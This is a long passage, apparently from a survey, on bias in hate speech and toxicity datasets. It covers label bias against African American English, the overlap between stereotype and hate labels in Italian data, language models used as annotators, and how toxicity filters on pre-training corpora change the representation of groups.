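Most datasets keep only the majority vote, which limits the benefit of a more representative pool of annotators. If a fifth of the annotators speak a dialect and three random annotators vote on each text, speakers of the dialect outnumber the other annotators on only about 10% of the texts.

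### Error and legitimate disagreement

Zhou and colleagues found a tweet in Founta's data whose author wishes to be less annoying. Annotators had labelled it toxic, perhaps because it contains a mildly rude word. Few people would defend that label, but other tweets have no obviously correct label.

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 Black, LGBTQIA+ and female annotators to label posts containing a slur against their own group that some members have reclaimed. Agreement was low for all three slurs, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.06 and 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was also low when annotators made the same assumption about a post's author. On whether to report a post as hate speech, alpha was 0.18 if they assumed the author belonged to the group and 0.15 if they assumed the opposite. These figures are rough because the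 sample was small, was recruited through networks for AI researchers and received no training. They are still evidence against the common remedy of asking a few members of a group and treating their answer as the group's.

Training doesn't remove disagreement either. The Gab Hate Corpus contains 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, labelled by 18 research assistants who had trained in person. An earlier version of Davani's paper, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), gives their agreement as 0.23 on Fleiss's kappa, which also corrects for chance, and as 0.67 on a measure that suits rare labels better. With two possible labels, the second measure is 2P − 1, where P is the share of annotator pairs that agree, so P was about 84%. Much of that agreement would be expected by chance, because most posts were plainly not hateful and annotators who nearly always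 answer "no" will usually agree. Kappa is (P − C) / (1 − C), where C is the agreement expected by chance, so a kappa of 0.23 implies that C was about 79%.

A text may have no single true label for offensiveness, because offensiveness depends on the reader as well as the text. A narrower question, such as whether most speakers of a dialect would take a greeting as an insult, does have an answer, and annotators who do not speak the dialect can get it wrong. Errors are therefore easier to separate from disagreement once a project has decided whose reaction counts. Many datasets do not specify this and record the majority view of their annotators.

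*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Bias Mitigation Methods for Hate Speech Detection* (Fillies, Wawerek and Paschke, 2025) lists three ways to deal with doubtful labels: dropping the examples, correcting the labels or keeping several labels for each text. Correction suits mistakes like the one about the annoying person. Keeping several labels is more faithful for reclaimed slurs, but a program that has to decide whether to delete a post must still combine them into one answer.

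### African American English in toxicity data

The best-known evidence of label bias comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which examined Founta's 100,000 tweets and another 25,000 collected by Davidson and colleagues. A statistical model estimated the probability that each tweet was in African American English. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in Davidson's data and 0.35 with "abusive" in Founta's.

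Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset and counted how often it wrongly applied the label:

| Training data | Wrong label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The classifier trained on Davidson's data was also more likely to miss offensive or hateful tweets in white-aligned English. It labeled 7.9% of them harmless, compared with 1.1% of those in African American English.

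These figures count the tweets for which the classifier disagreed with the annotators, not the tweets with wrong labels, so the 46.3% are tweets that the annotators had not called offensive. The classifier had generalised from the other tweets in the dialect, many of which had the label "offensive". The annotators may have misjudged those tweets, or Davidson and colleagues may have collected unusually offensive ones, since they began with a list of terms from a hate speech database.

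A second experiment tested the annotators directly. Sap and colleagues took 1,351 tweets from the two datasets and had new workers label them, with five labels per tweet in each of three conditions. One group of workers received no extra information, another learned the tweet's probable dialect, and a third was encouraged to consider the author's probable race. The table shows how often they answered "yes" for tweets in African American English:

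| Information given | Offensive to anyone? | Offensive to you? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Probable race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The text was the same in every condition, so the differences must come from how people judged it. All the differences were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on whether workers themselves found the text offensive. The experiment doesn't prove that the lower figures are correct. About 75% of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. But speakers of the dialect understand some of the phrases as harmless. "I saw his ass yesterday" means the same as "I saw him yesterday", but Perspective API gave the first a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

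### Stereotypes about the group under attack

Whereas Sap's annotators misjudged text written by a group, Davani and colleagues examined labels for text about groups. In their first study, the 857 adults who passed the checks rated eight groups, including Muslims, immigrants and liberals, for warmth and competence, then labelled 56 posts about these groups. Each extra point a group received for competence, on an eight-point scale, was associated with 3% more hate speech labels on posts about that group. Warmth ratings made no significant difference.

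The second study used the Gab Hate Corpus, which has no record of its annotators' stereotypes, so Davani and colleagues used word embeddings instead, scoring each group by how close its name was to words for competence and warmth. The trained annotators disagreed more about posts on groups with low scores. The majority label was also more often "hateful" for posts about groups with low competence scores, the reverse of the first study's finding. Davani and colleagues suggest that training had made these annotators, most of them young, educated and liberal, alert to hatred of marginalised groups. They also suggest that posts about these groups on Gab may really have been more hateful.

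For the third study, they trained three kinds of classifier on the corpus, each 100 times on a different random 80% of the posts. All three flagged harmless posts as hate speech more often when the posts mentioned groups with low scores for warmth or competence. The results for missed hate speech were inconsistent.

This work is only indirect evidence that classifiers learn annotators' stereotypes, though people often cite it as proof. Only the first study measured annotators' own beliefs, and no classifier was trained on those participants' labels. The later studies show that classifier errors follow stereotypes in the language as a whole. Classifiers could have learned these from annotators' labels or from a corpus in which some groups appear mostly in hateful posts.

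### Correct labels and skewed examples

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, had already shown that a corpus can have this effect without any wrong labels. They worked at Jigsaw, where an early classifier had rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. It had learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, where "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments were toxic, so the probability that a comment containing "gay" was toxic was roughly

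(0.03 × 0.096) / 0.005 = 58%

The same calculation gives 9%, close to the average, for "atheist", which occurred in 0.09% of toxic comments and 0.10% of all comments. A classifier that treats "gay" as a sign of toxicity has therefore learned a real pattern in its training data. Each label may be correct, but the data has too few non-toxic comments that use the word "gay".

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 such examples, taking passages that contained the affected identity terms from Wikipedia articles. They assumed these passages were harmless, and in a check of 1,000, 99.5% were. They added enough to bring the share of toxic text for each term down to the average. By the rounded figures above, "gay" alone would need about 3,200. They also matched the passages to the comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier could otherwise have learned that only long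 texts containing "gay" are harmless.

To test the result, they inserted 51 identity terms into sentence templates such as "I am a … person, ask me anything" and "I hate all …". They compared the false positive rate for each term t with the overall rate:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

The total fell from 74.13 to 52.94. When the researchers added 4,620 random passages instead, it rose to 77.72, so the improvement came from the identity terms, not the extra text. Each of the 51 terms can add at most 1 to the total for a single classifier, so these totals probably cover all ten versions of each classifier they trained. The average gap for a term would then have shrunk from about 15 percentage points to 10. Accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed.

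Elsafoury and Abercrombie classify this problem as selection bias, which fits its cause. Label bias also produces a classifier that flags harmless text connected with a group, but it requires a different remedy. Adding harmless sentences in African American English would do little good if annotators then labelled them offensive.

### Filtering and relabelling

Zhou and colleagues compared two ways of repairing data that already has biased labels. The first kept only the third of Founta's tweets that a classifier had found hardest to learn, on the theory that easy examples let it rely on shortcuts such as treating a dialect as toxic. The second changed the labels. The researchers used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite African American English tweets labeled toxic into white-aligned English, and if a classifier rated the new version as harmless, they relabeled the original as non-toxic. This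 changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 tweets, or 12%. The researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84%.

They trained a new classifier on each version of the data. The last column shows how much more often it flagged tweets by African American authors than tweets by white authors, in a separate collection where the authors had stated their race:

| Training data | Correlation between dialect and toxic label | False positives in African American English | Gap between authors |
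|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.41 | 16.8% | 5.4 points |
| Random third | 0.40 | 16.7% | 5.0 points |
| Hardest third | 0.29 | 13.7% | 5.3 points |
| Relabelled | 0.35 | 12.7% | 3.7 points |

Filtering weakened the link between dialect and toxicity in the data more than relabelling did, but relabelling produced the less biased classifier. The difference is clearest in the last column, where filtering achieved almost nothing. An example can be hard to learn because its label is wrong, so a filter that keeps hard examples may keep some of the mistakes it is meant to remove.

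The false positive rates probably understate the problem for every classifier in the table. The same annotators labelled the training and test tweets, so if they wrongly labelled a harmless test tweet as toxic, a classifier that flagged it counted as correct. Zhou and colleagues warn against using their relabelling method in practice, because GPT-3's training data probably contained little African American English. They recommend hiring annotators who speak the dialect.

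### Language models as annotators

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to label data. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) cites studies in which models matched or exceeded the average accuracy of human annotators on tasks including hate speech detection. Accuracy here usually means agreement with existing human labels, so a model can score well by reproducing the bias in those labels.

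Information unrelated to the text can also change a model's labels. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* found that a model's hate speech labels changed when the prompt assigned it a different personality type. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) cites similar effects from mentioning a political party or a place. One response is to measure how much people agree with each other before judging the models. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026), which tested 17 models on hate speech in Bangla, did this by having 55 people from varied backgrounds label 100 samples.

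Telling annotators about dialect helped in Sap's experiment, but telling a model may not. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that all the models it tested associated negative adjectives with speakers of regional dialects and treated those speakers worse in decisions. Describing someone as a dialect speaker increased the bias more than showing the model a sentence in dialect. These tasks differ from judging whether a tweet is offensive, so the results don't directly contradict Sap's. But a developer who adds a note about dialect to a labelling prompt should check that it doesn't make the labels worse.

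Majority voting is also less useful when a model assigns the labels. Three human annotators may have different biases, some of which cancel out, but three runs of one model have the same biases.

### From labelled comments to unlabelled corpora

Pre-training text has no toxicity labels, but label bias can still affect it through the filters that clean it. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) divides these filters into those that block web addresses, those that search for forbidden words and those that use a classifier. The classifiers have often been proprietary products that outsiders can't inspect.

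The filter for Dolma, an open English corpus of three trillion tokens, is an exception. *Dolma* (2024) reports that the corpus's developers trained two small classifiers on Jigsaw's labelled comments, one to recognise hate and the other obscene or sexual content. They ran both on every sentence from Common Crawl and removed sentences that scored above a threshold. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes another filter for pre-training data, trained on 320,000 Jigsaw examples explicitly to match Perspective API. In both cases, the judgements of people who labelled online comments help determine which sentences a language model will learn from.

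The threshold for removing text determines how much a toxicity classifier's mistakes matter. Dolma's developers tried 0.4, which removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the text, and 0.0004, which removed 29.1% to 34.9%. The lower threshold removes a sentence even if the classifier rates it as only slightly likely to be toxic. Models trained on the more strictly filtered text generally did better on standard tests. The developers still chose 0.4, but only because they needed enough text, and they planned to use stricter thresholds in later versions. They knew that existing toxicity detectors discriminate against minorities.

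If a filter used to build a corpus has learned from biased labels that a dialect is offensive, it will remove harmless sentences in that dialect. The finished corpus will contain less text in the dialect than there was on the web, and it will have no labels for an auditor to correct.

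## Why the categories overlap

The hate and toxicity classifiers behind these filters also catch some stereotypes, because many toxic sentences contain one. Görge and colleagues give this as their example of overlap between types of data bias, and acknowledge that the types can be hard to separate sharply. The overlap has four causes, and better definitions would remove only one of them.

### Four causes

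Some definitions cover the same words. Shouting a slur at a stranger, for example, meets Görge and colleagues' definitions of both derogatory language and hate speech. Other definitions fall entirely within broader ones. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (Dev, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) describes five "non-mutually exclusive" harms, including disparagement, which is anything that presents a group as less valuable. Dehumanising people, such as by comparing them to vermin, always disparages them, but many disparaging remarks don't dehumanise anyone.

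A single sentence can also fit several categories. "Pensioners are too stupid to vote, so keep them out of the polling station" makes a claim about old people's abilities, insults them and calls for discrimination. Even careful definitions would not put it in only one category. Its parts can still be separated, since "Keep pensioners out of the polling station" calls for the same discrimination without making a claim about their abilities.

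The same bias can appear in single sentences and across the dataset. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about old people and 1,000 about young people, and "slow" occurs in 20 of each. Someone then adds 60 sentences that say old people are slow. The word now occurs in 80 of 1,060 sentences about old people, or 7.5%, compared with 2% for young people. The difference looks like an implicit stereotype, but it comes entirely from the explicit ones that were added. In the nurse corpus, a similar difference arises without any explicit statement. Removing the explicit stereotypes and counting again would distinguish the two cases.

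Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. According to ODESIA's *hate detection*, a catalogue page for language datasets, the Spanish collection DETEST-Dis labels individual texts as containing explicit or implicit stereotypes. Görge and colleagues instead use "implicit" for a pattern that no single sentence states.

Erasure can also occur either in a single sentence that denies a group exists or across a whole corpus that fails to mention it. Dev and colleagues argue that the effects of both erasure and stereotyping are clearest across many examples, and that each can cause the other. They point out that the United States has female surgeons, though fewer than male ones. If a corpus mentions only male surgeons, the omission erases the women and creates an implicit stereotype about the job.

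Categories can also overlap because detectors respond to more than the concept they are supposed to measure. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) found that hate speech detectors were accurate on intense stereotypes but less accurate on mild ones. They also tended to classify harmless posts as hateful if the posts expressed negative emotions, such as sadness about hate speech. This overlap comes from the detector, so a better one would reduce it even if the text and the definitions stayed the same.

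### Toxic language and explicit stereotypes

Toxic language and explicit stereotypes often occur together, but each also occurs alone:

| | Contains a stereotype | Contains no stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | "Pensioners are too stupid to vote." | "Shut up, you idiot." |
| Not toxic | "Asian people are good at math." | "The library opens at nine." |

The flattering sentence about maths comes from *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever, 2025). A belief about a group can accompany admiration, contempt or a mixture of the two. Old people, for example, often have a reputation for being warm but not very competent. The maths sentence still assigns a fixed trait to people because of their group, and a pupil in that group who finds maths hard may suffer from the expectation.

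A toxicity detector would probably not flag that sentence. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021) uses Perspective API's definition of toxicity but notes that this definition covers only one kind of harm and leaves out stereotypes, as well as biases that appear only across many samples.

The table uses broad definitions of toxicity and stereotype. Görge and colleagues' narrower definition of toxicity would exclude "Shut up, you idiot", and the narrower definition of a stereotype in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* would exclude the remark about maths. With the broad definitions, three of the four sentences are problematic and one of them belongs to both categories. With the narrow definitions, only the sentence about pensioners is problematic, and because it belongs to both categories, the overlap looks total. Researchers using different definitions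 could therefore disagree about how much the categories overlap, even if they interpret every sentence the same way.

Dev and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish a stereotype from general disparagement. A disparaging sentence such as "[group] are the worst kind of people" works with almost any group, whereas a stereotype has to be well known in a particular culture. If "Norwegians" replaces "Asian people" in the sentence about maths, few readers would recognise the claim. The test is less useful for accusations that people make about many groups, such as laziness.

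### Counts from Italian tweets and headlines

To find out how often hate speech and stereotypes occur together, researchers need texts with separate labels for each. *HaSpeeDe 2 @ EVALITA2020* (Sanguinetti, Comandini and colleagues, 2020) describes such a collection, prepared for a competition between systems that detect hate speech in Italian. The labels concern immigrants, Muslims and Roma. A tweet demanding that a migrant rescue ship "must be sunk" is labelled hateful but not a stereotype. A tweet claiming that official statistics confirm that migrants come to Italy to live at others' expense is labelled a stereotype but not hateful, though some readers would disagree.

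Sanguinetti and colleagues give totals for each label, but not for the combinations. Frenda and colleagues, in *Killing me softly*, extended the collection and calculated Yule's Q, a measure of association that runs from −1 to 1:

Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

Here a is the number of texts with both labels, b the number labeled only as hateful, c the number labeled only as stereotypes, and d the number with neither. Frenda and colleagues report a Q of 0.80 for tweets and 0.96 for headlines. These values and the totals are enough to calculate the missing counts.

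For tweets, a Q of 0.80 means that ad is nine times bc. There are 9,524 tweets, of which 3,657 are hateful and 4,123 contain stereotypes, so

a × (1,744 + a) = 9 × (3,657 − a) × (4,123 − a)

and a is about 2,709. The same calculation for the 500 headlines gives 148:

| | Stereotype | No stereotype | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets | 2,709 | 948 | 3,657 |
| Other tweets | 1,414 | 4,453 | 5,867 |
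| Hateful headlines | 148 | 33 | 181 |
| Other headlines | 27 | 292 | 319 |

Because Q is rounded, the counts could be off by about a dozen for tweets and by one for headlines. The calculation also assumes that the Q for tweets covers the whole extended collection. If it covers only the training portion, the percentages below change by at most two points.

| | Tweets | Headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hateful texts that stereotype | 74% | 82% |
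| Share of stereotyping texts that are hateful | 66% | 85% |
| Agreement between the two labels (Cohen's kappa) | 0.49 | 0.74 |

The two shares for tweets differ because the same 2,709 overlapping tweets are divided by different totals. More tweets contain stereotypes than hate speech, so the overlap is a smaller share of the stereotyping tweets. For headlines, the totals are almost equal, so the shares are too. In ordinary text, where mild stereotypes may be far more common than hate speech, the gap could be much larger. If a corpus had 100 hateful sentences and 1,000 stereotyping ones, with 74 in both groups, 74% of the hateful sentences would contain stereotypes but only 7.4% of the stereotyping ones would be hateful.

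Kappa here measures agreement between the two labels as if they were two annotators answering one question. For tweets it is 0.49, which is moderate. According to *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), expert annotators of an earlier Italian collection, from which some of these tweets come, reached a kappa of only 0.45 with each other. So the labels "hateful" and "stereotype" match about as well as two experts did. Some of the mismatch between the labels is probably annotation error, and the underlying concepts may be closer than 0.49 suggests.

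Frenda and colleagues take the higher Q for headlines as a sign that newspapers, which can't print open insults, express hostility through stereotypes. The difference is too large to be due to chance, even with only 500 headlines. Q corresponds to an odds ratio of 9 for tweets and 49 for headlines, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28 to 85 for the headlines. But the headlines are about immigrants and come from four newspapers, so the result may not hold for news in general. The tweets come from keyword searches, which is partly why about 40% of them are hateful.

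There is some evidence of the same association in English. *Quantifying Stereotypes in Language* (2024) used language models to score 998 online comments for stereotypes, and the hateful comments scored higher. This is weaker evidence than the Italian labels, because the models' scores may partly reflect hostile wording rather than stereotypes.

Cignarella and colleagues go further and call stereotypes a foundation of hate speech. They cite the Pyramid of Hate, a diagram adapted from the Anti-Defamation League, in which jokes and stereotypes lie near the base and violence is at the top. If so, detecting stereotypes could give early warning of more serious harm. The Italian counts fit this theory but can't confirm it, since they show only that stereotypes and hate speech occur in the same texts. Testing for escalation would require following the same people or forums over time.

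### Double counting and borrowed detectors

The most obvious effect of overlap is double counting. Adding the 3,657 hateful tweets to the 4,123 stereotyping ones gives 7,780 problematic tweets, but the real number is

3,657 + 4,123 − 2,709 = 5,071

Adding the number of hateful tweets to the number of stereotyping tweets gives 7,780, which is 53% too high because tweets that are both are counted twice. If only the two totals are known, the correct number could be anywhere from 4,123, if every hateful tweet also stereotypes, to 7,780, if none does. With more than two types, an exact total requires the number of texts in every combination. Totals from different levels can't be added at all, because a count of stereotyping sentences and a demographic representation score of 0.216 have no common unit.

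Overlap also makes it hard to know what a detector has learned. If a program recognised hateful headlines perfectly but had no information about stereotypes, using its answers to predict stereotypes in the Italian headlines would give an F1 score of 0.83 for stereotypes and 0.91 for other headlines, a macro F1 of 0.87. The best stereotype detector in the competition scored 0.72. No perfect hate detector exists, but the comparison shows that a high score on this test would not prove that a program recognises stereotypes.

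This problem affected the competition. Sanguinetti and colleagues report that most teams built a hate speech detector and adapted it to stereotypes. The errors shared by the three best entries fit that explanation. In tweets, they missed 21% of the stereotypes in non-hateful texts but only 5% of those in hateful ones. In headlines, the figures were 35% and 28%. They also wrongly found stereotypes more often in hateful texts. Publishing separate results for hateful and non-hateful texts, as Sanguinetti and colleagues did, is a simple way to expose this weakness.

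One team, TheNorth, tried to use the overlap by training a single model on tweets labelled for both hate speech and stereotypes. On tweets, its macro F1 for hate speech rose from 0.790 to 0.809, but its score for stereotypes fell slightly, from 0.772 to 0.768. On newspaper headlines, both scores fell.

Researchers sometimes build the overlap into the training data. *Incorporating Human Explanations for Robust Hate Speech Detection* (2024) reused Social Bias Frames, a 2020 dataset that includes annotators' descriptions of the stereotypes behind posts. The researchers paired hateful tweets with these stereotypes as matches, and non-hateful tweets with random stereotypes as unrelated text. A model trained this way never sees a non-hateful tweet labelled as a match, so it has no example of a polite tweet that stereotypes. This may be acceptable for detecting hate speech, which was the purpose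 of the work, but the model would be a poor choice for finding stereotypes in an encyclopedia.

Catalogues can encourage developers to confuse one category with another. The ODESIA catalogue lists the DETESTS dataset under "hate detection", although its labels concern stereotypes, which appear in about 24% of its 5,629 sentences. A developer who treated those labels as hate labels would train a classifier to flag stereotypes that aren't hateful. Tests for bias can also mix categories. Dev and colleagues matched 43 existing measures with the harms each one covers, and associated Social Bias Frames with four: dehumanisation, disparagement, erasure and stereotyping. A developer can't tell from a single score on such a test which of the four a system has got wrong.

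### Exclusive classes, several labels and separate questions

If every text must go into exactly one class, the class counts sum to the number of texts, but they depend on which class takes priority. If annotators put the 2,709 overlapping tweets under hate speech, the stereotype class has only 1,414 tweets, about a third of those that contain stereotypes. If they put them under stereotypes, the hate speech class has only 948, about a quarter of those that contain hate speech. Creating a class for each combination avoids this choice. Two types need four classes, which is manageable, but the six types that Görge and colleagues find in single instances would need 64, most of them nearly empty.

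Giving each text several independent labels preserves the overlap and requires only six yes-or-no answers for the same six types. *Multilingual HateCheck* reports that the older tweets in the Italian collection had labels for hate speech, aggressiveness, offensiveness, irony, stereotype and intensity. Such labels are independent only in principle, because an annotator who has just marked a tweet as hateful may look harder for a stereotype in it, which would inflate the overlap. For the newer tweets, Sanguinetti and colleagues reduced this risk by having crowd workers label the hate speech while the organisers labelled the stereotypes. Researchers also need to publish the combinations of labels, because totals for each label don't show how often the types occur together.

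A third approach replaces the names of the types with simpler questions about the text. Annotators would answer three questions: whom it targets, what it claims about them and how hostile its tone is. For the four sentences in the first table, the answers might be:

| Sentence | Target | Claim about the group | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pensioners are too stupid to vote." | Old people | Lack of ability | Hostile |
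| "Shut up, you idiot." | One person | None | Hostile |
| "Asian people are good at math." | Asian people | Talent | Friendly |
| "The library opens at nine." | Nobody | None | Neutral |

A researcher who defines toxicity as any hostile language would select the first two rows, and one who requires an attack on a group would select only the first. Both could use the same annotations, so a disagreement about definitions would no longer require a new dataset. *FairPrism* (Fleisig, Amstutz and colleagues, 2023) took a similar approach with 5,000 texts written by AI systems. Its annotations record the extent of stereotyping and of demeaning content separately, as well as the groups targeted and whether the text would be appropriate in different applications.

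More questions also give annotators more chances to disagree. If two annotators agree on each of three questions 90% of the time, and their disagreements are unrelated, they agree on all three only 73% of the time. The questions also suit some types better than others. "Everyone can book an appointment on their phone" has a friendly tone, no target and no claim about a group, so this scheme would miss its exclusionary norm.

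### What a sentence does and what follows from it

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, look for a more principled division. Speech act theory is a branch of the philosophy of language that treats speaking as a way of doing things. The words "Can you pass the salt?" make a request, and one effect of that request may be that somebody passes the salt. Corvi and colleagues apply this distinction between words, acts and effects to harmful language. They treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as acts that reinforce a social hierarchy, and define the harm as an effect of those acts.

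| Act | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Presents members of a group as alike and different from others, and treats a trait as a sign of genuine membership | "Gay men are not very masculine" |
| Demeaning | Lowers a group by presenting it as different, without treating a trait as a sign of membership | "Obviously bisexuals are messed up" |
| Erasing | Ignores or denies real differences between groups | "There's no such thing as bisexuality" |

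Each act includes several patterns. For example, a slur and a call to avoid a group are both patterns of demeaning, so an annotator doesn't have to decide whether the slur is derogatory language or hate speech. The theory also removes overlaps caused by mixing acts with effects. An earlier list of harms had included people's reduced participation in public life alongside stereotyping and erasure. Corvi and colleagues classify reduced participation as an effect, which researchers would have to study by observing people because it can't be determined from the text. They treat name-calling between individuals, such as "Shut up, you idiot", as a separate kind of harm.

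But the boundary between stereotyping and demeaning is still hard to draw. Görge and colleagues would probably classify the sentence about bisexual people as a stereotype, because it expresses a belief about the group's traits. An annotator who calls it demeaning instead has to decide that it does not present being "messed up" as a sign of genuine membership, and the sentence offers little evidence either way. Flattery causes a similar problem. Corvi and colleagues say that stereotyping can glorify a group, and mention the portrayal of disabled people as inspirational. Yet they list glorification as a pattern of demeaning, and their example is praise for a group's bravery in adversity. A sentence that praises disabled people for their bravery therefore seems to fit both acts.

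Corvi and colleagues outline how to turn the theory into annotation guidelines but leave testing them to future work. Their definitions apply to individual utterances and would need adapting to cover patterns across many texts. As written, the definitions can't be used to classify the nurse corpus, in which no sentence stereotypes, demeans or erases anyone.

### Measurements instead of bins

All these remedies assume that overlap is a problem, but another view is that it is harmless as long as researchers treat the types as measurements rather than bins for sorting texts. Height and weight are related, but both are worth measuring, and every person has both. A sentence can likewise score high for both hostility and stereotyping. Sanguinetti and colleagues take this view when they call hate speech and stereotypes "orthogonal dimensions of abusive language" that need not coexist. "Orthogonal"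 is a slightly unfortunate word, because in statistics it usually means uncorrelated, and an odds ratio of 9 is a strong correlation. But the 948 tweets with only hate and the 1,414 with only stereotypes support their point that either can occur without the other.

Listing each measurement as a separate bias is the most sensible way to describe a corpus, and it suits Görge and colleagues' classification of biases by what is measured. It works less well when two measurements draw on the same evidence. If pointwise mutual information values and word embeddings both link "nurse" with "she", the two findings are not independent, because the same sentences produced both. A report that lists them as separate biases overstates the problem in the corpus, and it overstates the effect of a remedy if it counts both as improved after a single change.

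A developer cleaning a corpus also needs a rule that combines the scores into a decision to keep or delete each sentence. If the rule deletes only hostile sentences, stereotypes such as "Asian people are good at math" remain, but deleting all stereotypes also removes newspaper reports that quote them.

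## How removing toxic text affects other kinds of bias

Deleting a hostile sentence about a group also removes a mention of that group. If hostile sentences mention some groups more than others, filtering them out also changes the corpus's representation bias. Word lists and classifiers add to this effect by mistakenly deleting harmless sentences, and they delete more of them for some groups than for others.

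### The share formula

Suppose a group accounts for a share p of the sentences about people in a corpus. A filter removes a fraction a of the sentences about this group and a fraction b of the rest. The group's new share is

p′ = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 sentences about people, 1,000 are about a minority. If 200 of those 1,000 are insults, compared with 180 of the other 9,000, a perfect filter removes a = 20% of the sentences about the minority and b = 2% of the rest. The minority's share falls from 10% to 8.3%, even though the filter has made no mistakes. If the filter also deletes 80 harmless sentences about the minority, the share falls to 7.5%. Only those 80 sentences are a real loss to the minority, but the formula counts all 280 deletions the same way.

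The formula also shows when a filter barely changes a group's share of the corpus. Filtering multiplies the ratio of the group's sentences to all others by (1 − a)/(1 − b), where a and b are the fractions removed from each. A filter that removes 1% of the sentences about one group and none of the rest is very uneven, but it lowers this ratio by only 1%. If a and b are equal, the group's share stays the same, even if the filter removes half the corpus and leaves too few examples of a small group. The same arithmetic applies to filters for stereotypes, such as the one by Görge and colleagues.

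### Seven filters on Common Crawl

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and their data to find out how developers filter harmful text. They found eight approaches, including word lists, toxicity classifiers, lists of blocked websites and quality filters. Few developers had published their filtering programs, and the developers of ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, didn't mention filtering harmful text in their reports. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that developers have largely lost interest in cleaning pre-training data and now rely on correcting the model afterwards.

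They then tested seven filters on five samples from Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. A program found people's names and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. The average sample had 128,025 mentions of named people, of which 27,477 (21.5%) were of women.

Stranisci and Hardmeier report removal rates separately for Western men, Western women, and men and women of "post-colonial" origin. Combining the rates by gender and applying the share formula gives these results:

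| Filter | Women's mentions removed | Men's mentions removed | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist, mostly of sexual words | 4.0% | 2.2% | 21.2% |
| HateBase, a list of slurs | 0.6% | 0.4% | 21.4% |
| Perspective API | 0.1% | 0.1% | 21.5% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 21.4% |
| profanity-check, another classifier | 0.8% | 0.2% | 21.4% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 12.4% | 15.4% | 22.1% |
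| Quality filter based on WebText | 33.2% | 44.3% | 24.7% |

The shares are approximate because the published removal rates are rounded, and because the paper calls them percentages of sentences in one place and percentages of mentions in another.

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering for harm systematically makes women more under-represented. All five harm filters have this effect, but it is small. The blocklist removes women's mentions at almost twice the rate of men's, yet it lowers women's share by only 0.3 percentage points, which changes the demographic representation score from 0.285 to 0.288. Profanity-check removes women's mentions at nearly four times the rate of men's, but it changes women's share even less because it removes so little.

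The WebText filter has a much larger effect, raising women's share of mentions by more than three percentage points even though it deletes a third of the mentions of them. Stranisci and Hardmeier give this result less weight because quality filters don't reliably remove harmful text, so it is weak evidence of the side effects of harm detection. That is reasonable, but a developer who wants to know who appears in the finished corpus has to account for every filter. If the blocklist and the WebText filter acted independently, using both would leave women with about 24.4% of the mentions.

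The overall share also doesn't show which women are removed. Among the Western women in sentences flagged by the harm filters, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among their five most common occupations in the full samples. Deleting these sentences reduces the number of women in the corpus, but it probably also weakens the association between women and pornography. The corpus would therefore score worse on representation but might score better on implicit stereotypes.

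These figures cover only people listed in Wikidata, which has more entries for men and Westerners. They provide little evidence about sentences that mention "she", "Muslims" or "my neighbour". In the 2026 version of *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier add that deletion alone may not be an effective way to make models fair. They suggest using filters to guide human curators instead.

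### Quality filters

Developers usually build quality filters without information about toxicity. They train a classifier to tell reference texts from ordinary web pages, then discard pages that differ too much from the reference texts. For the WebText filter, the reference texts were pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

A filter that selects for good writing can make a corpus more toxic, because good writing can be toxic. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the WebText filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that the harm filters had flagged, so the flagged sentences' share of the corpus rose by about a quarter (0.693 / 0.55 = 1.26). The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences and either 90.5% or 93.5% of the flagged ones (the paper gives both figures).

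In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on differently filtered versions of two large corpora. Quality filtering improved the models' answers to most kinds of questions but also made them generate more toxic text. One likely reason is that books scored high for quality but contained more profanity and sexual content than other sources. This can't be the whole explanation, because removing the highest-quality documents also made models more toxic.

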